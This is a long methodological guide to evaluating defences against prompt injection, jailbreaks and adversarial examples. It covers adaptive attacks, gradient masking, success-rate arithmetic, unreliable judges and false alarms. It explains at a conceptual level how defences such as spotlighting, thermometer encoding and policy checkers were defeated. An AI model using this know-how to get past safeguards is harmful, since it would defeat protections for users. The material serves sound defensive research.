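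Public benchmarks can also end up in the LLM's own training data, and most developers do not disclose what those data contain. Evertz and colleagues reviewed 72 papers on LLMs and security from 2023 and 2024, and judged such leakage at least likely in 47. For 27 of these they had no direct evidence. In some cases, for instance, they knew only that the test data had been online before the model's training ended. Leakage could distort a security test in two ways. A model trained on published attacks may refuse those attacks but still accept new ones, and a model that has memorised a benchmark's ordinary tasks will seem more useful than it is.

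Authors can look for signs of leakage. Evertz and colleagues gave seven models the first half of each of 100 code-change descriptions and 100 functions from PrimeVul and asked for the rest. No model reproduced any of the missing halves, even approximately. Evertz and colleagues consider this strong evidence against leakage, but a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it. They also suggest comparing scores on material from before and after the end of training. A lower score on the newer material may point to leakage, but it could also mean that attacks have changed, as they did in the malware tests. The safest choice is a test set with only newer material.

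A sufficient description for the email paper might be: "We wrote 20 malicious instructions in June 2026, after both models had finished training, and put each into five emails in our own words. We removed near-copies and used none of these emails, or their instructions, to adjust the filter. The set contains no harmless emails. Anyone may reuse it for research." A reader would then know that the 100 attempts cover only 20 instructions, and that the test cannot measure how often the filter deletes text the user needs.

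## Reporting how hard a defence was tested

The 100 emails in the invented paper are a static test set, a fixed list of attacks written without knowledge of the defence. An attacker with a copy of the filter could instead reword a message until an instruction got through. An attack tuned against a particular defence is an adaptive attack.

Because "adaptive" has two meanings, *PIPETTE* (2026) calls attackers who know the defence "defense-adaptive" and attackers who learn from repeated queries "iterative-adaptive". The attacker with a copy of the filter fits both descriptions.

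### Why a failed attack proves little

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that for any given attack, someone can build a worthless defence that stops it. For example, if a test used 100 emails, a filter that deleted only the exact sentences in those emails would get a perfect score.

An attack can also fail because it is weak. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports how often three automated attacks succeeded against Google's Gemini 2.0 with various defences, including spotlighting, which marks untrusted text, and a classifier that checks retrieved data.

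| Automated attack | Classifier, attack not adapted | Spotlighting, attack not adapted | Spotlighting, attack adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor Critic | 68.2% | 18.0% | 82.4% |
| Beam Search | 0.4% | 13.0% | 64.8% |
| TAP | 37.6% | 75.2% | 82.2% |

A paper that tested the classifier only with Beam Search could have reported an almost perfect defence. Beam Search used 137,707 queries against the classifier, while TAP used 1,080, so a large number of queries does not guarantee a strong attack.

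### Defences that hid the gradient

The strongest attacks on image classifiers usually follow the gradient. If a defence makes the gradient useless, these attacks stop making progress, but the adversarial examples still exist and another method may find them.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018. All nine were said to withstand white-box attackers, and none came with a mathematical proof. Seven relied on hiding the gradient. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and the seventh partially, under the threat model in each paper.

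One of the defences, thermometer encoding, turned the brightness of each pixel into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes six ones and four zeros. A tiny change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged, so the attacker has no gradient to follow. Its designers had tested the defence with their own attack for this encoding, and the classifier still labelled 50% of images correctly. Athalye and colleagues ran the classifier unchanged but calculated the gradient as if the encoding changed smoothly with brightness, and their attack reduced accuracy to 0%.

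The original paper also reported 80% accuracy under attack when the encoding was combined with adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples. The new attack cut this to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The original results already gave reason to doubt the 80% figure, because adversarial examples made on a different model had lowered accuracy to 67%, while a white-box attack on the model itself, which should have done more damage, had left it at 80%.

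Another defence resized and padded each image at random. The paper proposing it tested an attack on a small set of fixed random patterns and dismissed a broader attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0%.

The two defences that kept their claimed accuracy both used adversarial training, and the better one classified 47% of images correctly under attack. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training still withstands adaptive attacks, but it scales poorly to large models and does not carry over to other threat models.

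### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests

Tramèr and colleagues report that the share of defence papers that tested against an adaptive attack rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then took thirteen defences from recent machine learning conferences, almost all of which had been tested this way, and got past every one without needing new techniques. Twelve of the thirteen defence teams replied and confirmed the results. Tramèr and colleagues chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, so they are not a random sample of the field.

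Tramèr and colleagues at first expected one defence to hold, because its authors seemed to have done everything right. The defence had a separate detector for each label. To get an image accepted as a cat, an attacker has to fool only the cat detector, but the defence authors' own attack could also try to fool the detectors for other labels. Tramèr and colleagues targeted one label at a time and kept the best result, which cut the share of images the defence handled correctly from 30% to 11%.

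In another case, one version of an attack succeeded 8.5% of the time and another 32%, although the two normally perform about equally well. Tramèr and colleagues looked at the code and found that the attack omitted a standard step. Their own attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% without setting off the detector once.

The same pattern appeared again with language models. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues defeated twelve LLM defences. The original papers reported near-zero attack success rates for most of them, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most.

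### A checklist of common errors

Carlini and colleagues published a checklist in 2019, based on errors they had seen in real evaluations. Many of its items are checks on the attack rather than the defence.

| What authors should check | Error it can catch |
|---|---|
| The attack targets the whole defence, with an objective that fits it. | The authors attacked only one component, or reused an attack built for another defence. |
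| The paper reports accuracy on ordinary inputs. | The defence rejects or misclassifies many harmless inputs. |
| An attack with many small steps beats an attack with one step. | The search gets stuck, often because the defence hides the gradient. |
| White-box attacks beat black-box attacks and random search. | The white-box attack is not using what the attacker knows. |
| Success rises with the permitted change, and reaches 100% when there is no limit. | The attack contains a mistake. |
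| Doubling the number of steps does not raise the success rate. | The authors stopped the attack too early. |
| The attack averages over any randomness in the defence. | The attack works only for one random draw. |
| The tests include attacks that the authors did not use in training. | The model has learned to resist one particular attack. |
| A newly invented attack breaks a defence known to be weak. | The new attack would fail against anything. |

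If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.5, the attacker can turn any image plain grey. No classifier can then do better than guessing, so a paper that reports higher accuracy under this attack must contain an error.

Authors should also combine attacks image by image. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on 50 of 100 images and a second attack fools it on the other 50. Tested separately, each leaves an accuracy of 50%. But an attacker can try both on every image and will always succeed. The figure to report is

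$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{a\in A} c(a,x_i)$$

where *A* is the set of attacks, *n* is the number of images, and *c* is 1 if the classifier labels image *xᵢ* correctly under attack *a* and 0 if it does not. In the example, the result is 0.

Carlini and colleagues warn authors against following the list mechanically. They expect some useless defences to pass every check, and some of the strongest defences known in 2019 did not pass them all. A later version of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) shows how the list can become a formality. Its appendix goes through each item, but the entry for a precise threat model mostly lists components that the defence lacks, such as a detector, and doesn't state the attacker's goal or knowledge.

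### A test of a defence outside the model

Several of these checks also apply to LLM agents. An adaptive attack should do at least as well as a standard one, and the standard attack should work when there is no defence. Both checks matter for Narisetty and colleagues' June 2026 evaluation of out-of-band defences, which restrict an agent's actions from outside the model. Most reported results for such defences came from static test sets.

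They tested one such defence, Progent, which checks every tool call against a policy. The checks follow fixed rules, but a language model writes and updates the policy, and the adaptive attack targeted that model. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. The table gives average attack success over three runs in three AgentDojo environments.

| Environment | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
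|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent clearly helped against the standard attack. The adaptive result is harder to interpret because the adaptive attack did worse than the standard one on average. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that changes meant to mislead the policy model also made the agent less likely to obey, and they accept that the low figure may reflect a weak attack. An attacker who knows the defence could use whichever attack works better in each environment, which would raise the mean to 4.8%. The zeros from the office environment lower every mean.

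The three runs gave similar results, but they repeated the same attacks, so they do not show how a different attacker would do. Narisetty and colleagues did not try an attack optimised with access to the model's internals, or one that uses only actions the policy already allows. They work for a company that builds security tools on the same principle as Progent. They describe their result as consistent with out-of-band defences being harder to beat, but not as proof.

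With the defence in place, the share of user tasks completed under the standard attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task took about 15 times as many model calls. A defence can also prevent attacks because it stops the agent from doing nearly any work. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a competing defence, reports that an agent using CaMeL, another out-of-band defence, completed no tasks in *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended tasks. A low attack success rate therefore means little unless the paper also reports how much useful work the agent did.

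### What a defence paper should report

Readers need to know who attacked the defence. Its designers understand it best, but they also want it to work. Carlini and colleagues advise them to try as hard as they can to break it once the design is finished. If outsiders took part, the paper should describe their experience and how long they had. Attackers' practice can also affect results. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which describes a competition held that year, notes that one model's late entry may have inflated its attack success rate.

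The paper should also report what the attackers knew and what feedback they received. An attacker who has the defence's code but sees only the agent's final action has a harder task than one who also sees the filter's score for each attempt.

The attacker's budget can change which attack looks strongest. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared jailbreak methods given the same number of calls to the target model. On one small Llama model, a method that uses an LLM to search for prompts succeeded on 60.5% of requests within five calls, compared with 43.5% for a method that tries random variations. Within 100 calls, the random method was ahead, with 96.0% compared with 91.5%. Readers can see this reversal if a paper plots success rate against budget, but not if it reports the success rate at only one budget.

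Counting calls leaves out the computing that goes into each attempt. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured the total arithmetic an attack required. A gradient-based attack on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 needed about 400 trillion operations per prompt to reach a 50% success rate, and one based on ready-made templates needed about 23 trillion. But He and colleagues object that outsiders cannot calculate this for closed models, and that providers limit calls, not arithmetic. Authors can avoid the dispute by separately reporting calls to the target, calls to any helper model, computing and human hours.

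Researchers disagree more deeply about whether making an attack require more resources counts as a defence. Ehghaghi and colleagues think that it can, because attackers weigh the resources they need against what they gain. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. Under either position, authors can claim that their defence raises the resources needed for an attack to a stated amount, but they cannot justify stopping an attack after a few steps and calling the defence robust.

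Papers should also report failed attempts. Tramèr and colleagues describe both the ideas that worked and those that did not, so that readers can see which possibilities remain. They also explain why they stopped attacking the defence with one detector per label, giving four reasons to doubt that they could lower its accuracy much further: the defence was simple, its detectors had a property seen in other robust models, the attack was also simple, and more steps and restarts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point.

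Even a thorough adaptive test would miss some errors. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes a guardrail whose measured benefit against an unchanged attack was statistically significant in three of four settings or in none, depending only on which text filled one internal slot. Authors should therefore state what the defence could read during the test.

For the email filter, an adequate account might read: "Two colleagues who had not worked on the filter attacked it for 40 hours each, with access to its code and weights. They also ran an automated search over 30,000 messages, using the filter's output as feedback. Four of our 20 instructions got through. The appendix lists the approaches that failed. We stopped after 10,000 further messages produced no new success." This is less impressive than "no successful injection in 100 attempts", but readers learn much more from it about what an attacker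 with a copy of the filter could do.

### Proofs and their assumptions

Such an account supports an empirical claim, that particular people failed to break a defence with particular means. A proof can cover every attack that satisfies its assumptions, including attacks nobody has thought of. Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs for classifiers where possible, but point out that these generally show only that no sufficiently small change can fool the model on a specific set of inputs, with no guarantee for other inputs. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) notes that researchers have also attacked defences that have such proofs. If the proof is correct, any attack that succeeds must fall outside what it covers.

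Proofs about agents, like Dongol's, depend on assumptions about the software around the model. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) lists the premises of its theorem in a table, including that the attacker cannot forge a trusted signature or compromise the monitor. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) lists what its model does not guarantee, including that the system has interpreted the user's intention correctly or that its main policy is correct.

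*Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) presents a defence that prevents an agent from producing any action its policy forbids, even when the attacker knows the policy, provided that the policy is sound. When language models selected the policies, however, some allowed too much, and adaptive attacks succeeded in about 10% of banking scenarios, more than static attacks did.

### No author can try every attack

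Defence authors cannot try every attack before a paper's deadline, but many of the failures had simpler causes. Tramèr and colleagues used only well-known tools, and some of the warning signs were already in the original papers. Reviewers can reasonably expect authors to find problems like these.

Independent testers, who have no stake in the defence and bring different ideas, can do some of the rest. But few researchers take on the work. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that only one paper re-evaluated earlier defences for every ten that proposed new ones. Tramèr and colleagues also concluded in 2020 that no automated tool could replace an attack designed by hand. The tools they had in mind ran fixed algorithms. An AI agent that can read a defence's code and write its own attack may change that, although an agent's failure to break a defence would not prove the defence secure.

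Public competitions bring in more people. NIST calls them a key way to close the gap between fixed benchmarks and real attackers, who keep changing their methods. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a competition in which 464 participants attacked 13 models and made 67,634 submissions, of which 8,648 succeeded. Dziemian (2026) reported for the organisers that every model failed at least some of the time, including SecAlign-70B, which Meta had trained to resist prompt injection. But most defences in research papers will never attract hundreds of attackers, and participants may concentrate on whichever target looks easiest.

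Authors can also make narrower claims. Athalye and colleagues recommend specific claims that others can test, such as a stated accuracy against changes of a stated size by an attacker with full access to the model. A narrow claim can still be too weak to be useful. If the email paper claimed only to resist attackers who do not know about the filter, the claim would be true, but Carlini and colleagues regard such resistance as a bare minimum that gives no reason to expect the defence to withstand other attackers.

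## Attack success rates, false alarms and uncertainty

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attack goals, that count as successful under a stated rule. The invented email paper's "no successful injection in 100 attempts" is a rate of 0%. The same experiment can produce very different rates depending on what counts as an attempt, what counts as a success, who judges success, and what number the successes are divided by.

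### Six rates from one experiment

Suppose the assistant in the email paper also receives the 100 emails without the filter. The emails contain 20 malicious instructions, each in five emails. The assistant opens 64 of the emails. After opening ten of these, it tries to forward an invoice to a stranger. The mail server rejects two of the attempts, so eight invoices leave the account. One instruction works in all five of its emails. Three others work in one email each, but not in the first one sent. The two rejected attempts come from two other instructions.

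| What the authors count | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions that worked in their first email | 1 of 20 | 5% |
| Emails after which an invoice left the account | 8 of 100 | 8% |
| Emails after which the assistant tried to forward an invoice | 10 of 100 | 10% |
| Invoices sent, as a share of the emails that the assistant opened | 8 of 64 | 12.5% |
| Instructions that worked in at least one email | 4 of 20 | 20% |
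| Instructions that the assistant tried to obey at least once | 6 of 20 | 30% |

All six rules are legitimate, but measuring the unprotected assistant by the last and the protected one by the first would make almost any filter look good.

Dividing by the number of emails the assistant opened makes sense when a paper is measuring how the model handles attacks it has read. Anthropic used this kind of denominator for its browser agent, counting only attacks the model encountered. The drawback is that the resulting rate leaves out any benefit from a defence that keeps the agent from encountering attacks.

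### More attempts, higher rates

If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

An attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts, and a 63% chance in 100 attempts.

When a goal counts as achieved if any attempt works, making more attempts can raise the success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a comparison between two jailbreak methods on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open-weight model. GCG uses gradients to find a string of characters that makes the model more likely to comply when added to a harmful request. Generation exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model chooses its words. The paper that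 introduced generation exploitation reported success on 89% of requests, compared with 31% for GCG. But GCG got one response per request, while generation exploitation got 392, from which a scoring program picked the most promising. Even a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries.

Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 models. A single response was harmful about 20% of the time under nearly all the settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose as the settings became more random. Two extreme cases show how this can happen. If 20 of 100 requests always work and the other 80 never do, one try succeeds 20% of the time on average, and 49 tries still succeed on only 20 requests. If every request works 20% of the time, the average for one try is the same, but 49 tries will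 succeed on practically all 100. The more random settings moved the models towards the second case.

They also sent Llama 2 7B Chat harmful requests without any jailbreak, 50 times each, with highly random sampling. For 83% of the requests, at least one response was judged harmful. In an earlier study that also allowed about 50 tries, the best of 17 jailbreak methods succeeded on 88% of requests to this model, and most succeeded on fewer than 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, a jailbreak paper that reports the best of many tries should show that its method beats sending the unmodified request the same number of times.

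AI companies publish similar figures in system cards, the testing reports they release with new models. Anthropic's cards have reported prompt injection results by number of attempts. The examples below come from VentureBeat and two articles in The Decoder, *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Gray Swan is a security firm that tests models from several companies.

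| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no safeguards | 0% | 0% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, general test | Not quoted | 5.5% after 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, general test | Not quoted | 2.0% after 15 |

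Safeguards lowered the attack success rate against Opus 4.6 from 78.6% to 57.1%. No attack succeeded against the same model in the coding test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 also covers coding, computer use and browser use separately.

If the attempts on Opus 4.5 had been independent and equally likely to work, a 4.7% success rate for one attempt would have risen to 38% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rate after 100 attempts was much lower, at 63%, probably because some scenarios are harder than others and attacks that fail in a hard scenario tend to fail there again. An attacker who learns from failures could raise the rate. The formula can't show which effect is larger, so authors have to run the repeated attempts and report the results.

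A success rate per attempt is also easy to mistake for an attacker's chance of succeeding over many attempts. In the browser tests mentioned above, Anthropic allowed an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment. With improved safeguards, 1.4% of attacks against Opus 4.5 succeeded. If the attempts were independent, an attacker with 100 of them would have about a 76% chance of succeeding at least once. The true chance is probably lower, for the reason just given, but it can't be calculated from the published rate.

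### What no successes can show

With the filter in place, none of the 100 emails worked, but the true success rate could still be above zero. If each email has a chance *p* of working, the probability that all *n* emails fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result by setting this probability to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

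For 100 emails, *p* is 2.95%, which is the 95% upper confidence bound. If the true rate were 3%, fewer than one in 20 such experiments would end without a success. The abstract's result is therefore compatible with a filter that would let a fraudster collect nearly 300 invoices by sending 10,000 similar emails. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 independent attempts without a success.

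The email paper's 100 emails contain only 20 different instructions, so they are not 100 independent attempts. A filter that catches an instruction in one email will probably catch it in the other four, so those four add little information. If all five emails with the same instruction always had the same outcome, *n* would be 20 and the bound would be 14%. If their outcomes are only partly correlated, a standard correction divides the number of emails by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of emails per instruction and *ρ* is the correlation between their outcomes. With *m* = 5 and *ρ* = 0.5, the 100 emails count as about 33 independent attempts, and the bound is roughly 9%.

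Researchers can't estimate *ρ* from an experiment with no successes, because every outcome is the same. They could estimate it from the test without the filter, though the filter may change *ρ*, or report the bound for 20 attempts as the cautious figure. The problem is worse in InjecAgent, which has 1,054 cases but only 62 attacker instructions. With no successes, the bound would be 0.3% if all the cases were independent and 4.7% if only the instructions were independent.

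According to The Decoder, no attack on a browser agent running Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 test scenarios. If the scenarios are independent, up to 2.3% of similar ones could be vulnerable to the same attackers. Neither this bound nor the email paper's covers other kinds of attacks, such as messages tuned against a copy of the filter.

### Who decides that an attack worked

A program can check whether an attack caused an invoice to be sent from an account. It is harder to decide whether a chatbot's answer to a harmful request counts as a successful jailbreak, and researchers often have thousands of answers to assess. The simplest method is to search the answers for stock refusal phrases. Many researchers now use an automated judge instead, either a classifier trained for the task or a general-purpose LLM prompted to give a verdict.

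Souly, Lu and colleagues point out in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) that an answer can be useless even when it is not a refusal. According to Gao's summary of their work in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026), many jailbreaks with high reported success rates produced answers with little real content. Souly, Lu and colleagues also released an automated judge that other researchers have used to score the harmfulness of answers from 0 to 1.

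Gao compared four open-weight judges with the majority verdict of three people on 596 answers. The judges were a classifier from the jailbreak benchmark HarmBench and three small general-purpose models. The last column of the table, calculated from Gao's figures, gives the success rate a paper would have reported with each judge.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 45% |
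| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

From the same answers, one author could report that an attack works more than half the time and another that it almost never does. Gao did not tune the prompts for the general-purpose models or test leading closed models, which may be better judges.

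Authors can correct for a judge's errors if they know how common they are. Chouldechova and colleagues write the rate that a judge will report on average as

$$R=T\alpha+F(1-\alpha)$$

where *α* is the true success rate, *T* is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and *F* is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Solving for *α* gives (*R* − *F*)/(*T* − *F*).

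Gao suggests a simpler correction for judges that flag too much, which is to multiply the reported rate by the judge's precision. This works on the 596 answers, turning 53% into 44%. But precision depends on the share of answers that are harmful. The HarmBench classifier flagged about 16% of the harmless answers. If an attack really worked 2% of the time, the classifier would report about 18%, and Gao's correction would lower that only to 15%. Solving the equation would recover the 2%, as long as *T* and *F* were the same for the new answers.

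The judges that decide whether an attack succeeded may not be accurate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four judges on answers that five attack methods had obtained from four models. People labelled 6,642 of these answers. On a balanced selection, the judges were right only slightly more often than chance, and their accuracy varied with the combination of attack and model. The test was harder than normal use because people labelled only answers that the StrongREJECT judge had already flagged, which excluded most plain refusals, the answers that are easy to recognise. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of the flagged answers harmful, although the percentages printed beside the counts are swapped.

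The human labelers also counted an answer as harmful if it attempted to comply, even if its instructions would have failed in practice. StrongREJECT objects to treating empty answers as successes, and an author who shares that concern would count fewer successes.

False alarms inflate the success rate most when an attack makes many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, an attack with 392 attempts per request will appear to succeed on 98% of requests even if the model never complies. One attack in *A Coin Flip for Safety* makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, with random changes to the text. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after a correction for the judge's precision. Using several judges did not solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all of them made the same mistake. Collecting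 several flagged answers per request, instead of stopping at the first, helped more.

Gao also tried to fool the judges without changing the harmful text. Adding a one-sentence refusal before the text reversed between 39% and 88% of the general-purpose models' correct verdicts, but almost none of the HarmBench classifier's. But a gradient attack that used the classifier's weights reversed 21 of 30 verdicts. With only 30 cases, the 95% confidence interval for that 70% rate runs from 54% to 86%.

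*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) checked its automated judge against 600 jailbreak attempts labelled by hand. The judge counted 2.3% of the failed attempts as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. At those rates, a true success rate of 40% would appear as about 32%. The judge missed 33% of successful jailbreaks in biology but only 11.4% in cyber security, so the leaderboard could make models look safer on biology than on cyber security even if they were equally vulnerable. The labellers were not experts in these subjects and may also have made mistakes.

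Some tests of agents don't need a judge. Alpay and Alpay plant an exact marker, such as an invented secret, and search the output for it. Because the model may produce the marker without an attack, they also run each test with harmless content and subtract the rate at which the marker appears there. A match proves that the secret leaked, but the search can miss a leak if the model paraphrases the secret.

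### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that readers can compare two attack success rates if two conditions hold. First, the underlying probabilities that the rates estimate must be worth comparing. Each probability depends on the definition of success, the kinds of goals the attacker has, and the conditions of the attack. A medical trial that compared two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another would fail this condition however many patients it enrolled, and so does a comparison of the best of 392 tries with a single try. Second, each measured rate must be a valid estimate of its probability.

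Poorly chosen requests can break the second condition, and a high success rate on them is weak evidence about safety. One study of jailbreaks used 160 requests that were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies, but models complied with 31% to 52% of them without any jailbreak. One of the requests was for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy. They judged that answering one would clearly violate the policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline.

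A judge's errors can also make two equally safe models look different. Suppose that attacks on models A and B both succeed half the time. On A's answers, the judge recognises 76% of the successes and wrongly flags 16% of the failures, so it reports a success rate of 46%. On B's answers, the figures are 90% and 30%, so it reports 60%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both models, so overall accuracy would not reveal the problem. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want authors to report a judge's errors separately for each model and attack method. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) partly does this by splitting each classifier's errors on two benchmarks into false positives and false negatives.

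Confidence intervals cover only the chance variation between samples, so they don't correct any of this. Readers usually can't recalculate a rate under a different rule either, because they would need the outcome of every attempt. Many authors don't even explain how they combined the attempts into one number.

Attack success rates from different system cards also need to be compared with caution. According to VentureBeat, an adaptive attacker succeeded against Opus 4.8 on 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment. The older Opus 4.6 had a rate of 0% in its coding test. The newer model may be more vulnerable, but the attacks or the environments may also have changed between the two cards.

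### Rare attacks and false alarms

When attacks are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even if its error rates are low. Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless inputs, and one input in 10,000 is an attack. A million inputs then contain 100 attacks, of which the detector catches 99. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless inputs, so only 99 of its 10,098 alarms, or about 1%, are correct.

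*Agentic Security* (2026) gives the general formula, which is Bayes' rule:

$$\text{share of alarms that are right}=\frac{\pi\eta}{\pi\eta+(1-\pi)\phi}$$

Here *π* is the share of inputs that are attacks, *η* is the share of attacks that the detector catches, and *φ* is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Raising *η* from 99% to 100% would hardly change the share of alarms that are correct, but reducing *φ* from 1% to 0.01% would raise that share to about half.

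If half of the inputs in a test are attacks, 99% of this detector's alarms will be right, and the problem will not show. But an email user who receives 100 messages a day would get about one false alarm a day and one real attack about every 100 days. The harm depends on what happens after an alarm. If a second, more careful check follows, false alarms do little harm. If the filter deletes part of the message, the user loses part of a legitimate message about once a day.

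The rule also explains some inflated attack success rates. *Agentic Security* describes a testing tool that reported many successful jailbreaks, but most were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. It estimates that the simple pattern-matching judges in such tools recognise about 90% of real successes and wrongly flag about 30% of harmless answers. If 5% of attempts really succeeded, only about 14% of the successes such a judge reported would be real.

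Researchers who study membership inference have changed their main measure of attack success. Many papers reported average accuracy on a set in which half the records were members of the training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2022) argued that average accuracy does not show whether an attack can identify any member with confidence. They proposed reporting the true positive rate, the share of members that the attack identifies, at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1% of non-members. Most earlier attacks did poorly on this measure.

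Two invented attacks on a model trained only on patients with one disease show the difference.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Members flagged | 60% | 2% |
| Non-members flagged | 40% | 0.01% |
| Average accuracy | 60% | 51% |
| Flagged people who are members, if half of those tested are | 60% | 99.5% |
| Flagged people who are members, if 1 in 100 of those tested is | 1.5% | 67% |

Attack A has the higher average accuracy, but it reveals little about any individual. Attack B is barely better than guessing by that measure, yet the few people it flags have very probably lost their privacy. A test at a low false positive rate would favour attack B, but it requires many non-members. With only 1,000 non-members, a rate of 0.1% is a single false alarm, and one more would double the measured rate.

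### What a defence costs its users

Suppose an unprotected agent completes 80 of 100 tasks and obeys the attacker in 20. A defence that makes it refuse half of all tasks at random would leave it with 40 completed tasks and 10 successful attacks. The attack success rate would fall from 20% to 10%, but there would still be one successful attack for every four completed tasks.

Wang and colleagues tested eight defences against prompt injection for security, usefulness and overhead. None did well on all three. Some of the defences that restrict an agent's actions took up to three times the normal time and computing, or refused so early that the agent became unusable for complex tasks. Defences that filter or mark the text had less overhead but failed against more sophisticated attacks.

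A defence paper should therefore report how many ordinary tasks the agent completes with and without the defence, both during an attack and when there is none. It should also report how much time and cost the defence adds. Its harmless test cases should include some that resemble attacks. For the email filter, one might be a message from the user's accountant that says "please forward this invoice to the finance team".

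If the email paper's filter damaged none of 1,000 independent harmless emails in a test, the upper bound on its false alarm rate would be 0.3%. A user who receives 100 emails a day could still have one damaged every three or four days.

Companies also accept some false alarms. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for the classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity requests to Claude Fable 5.1, and it acknowledges in the system card that they will still block some harmless requests. These classifiers raise fewer false alarms than Claude Fable 5's did at launch, but they are more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

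Most filters have an adjustable threshold, and a stricter one lets fewer attacks through but damages more ordinary messages. Authors should report both rates at the same threshold, chosen before they see the test results. Otherwise they could report the attack success rate from a strict setting and the usefulness from a lenient one, even though no single setting achieves both.

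## Stating limitations and model versions

The email paper's test uses only 20 different instructions, no harmless emails, and one version of each model. Not all of these weaknesses can be fixed before the deadline. Readers can still rely on the paper if it explains how the remaining ones affect the result, usually in a limitations section near the end.

### What a useful limitation states

A useful limitation identifies the claim it narrows, the direction in which the result may be wrong, and the likely size of the error. Authors often write something vaguer, such as "Our evaluation covers a limited number of emails and models, so our results may not generalise. We leave a broader study to future work." This is true of almost any paper, and it doesn't help readers judge how far to trust the 0% in the abstract.

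A better version might be: "Our result of no successful injections in 100 attempts applies only to attackers who do not have a copy of the filter. We used 20 different instructions, so the true success rate of similar ones could be as high as 14%. In a second test, where attackers had a copy of the filter, 4 of the 20 instructions got through. We did not measure how often the filter deletes text that users need." The last sentence gives no rate, but it shows a company what to test before buying the filter.

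Sometimes the direction is unknown too. If the provider updates the model behind the assistant, attacks could become more or less successful, and the authors can only say that they don't know which. Other limitations restrict the scope of a result without casting doubt on the number. If all the emails were in English, the measured rate may be correct for English but provide no evidence about Spanish.

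Many people read only the abstract, so a serious limitation belongs there too. NeurIPS (2026) asks authors to state important assumptions and limitations in the abstract or introduction. The email paper's abstract could read "no successful injection in 100 attempts by attackers without access to the filter".

### Nine pitfalls in 72 papers

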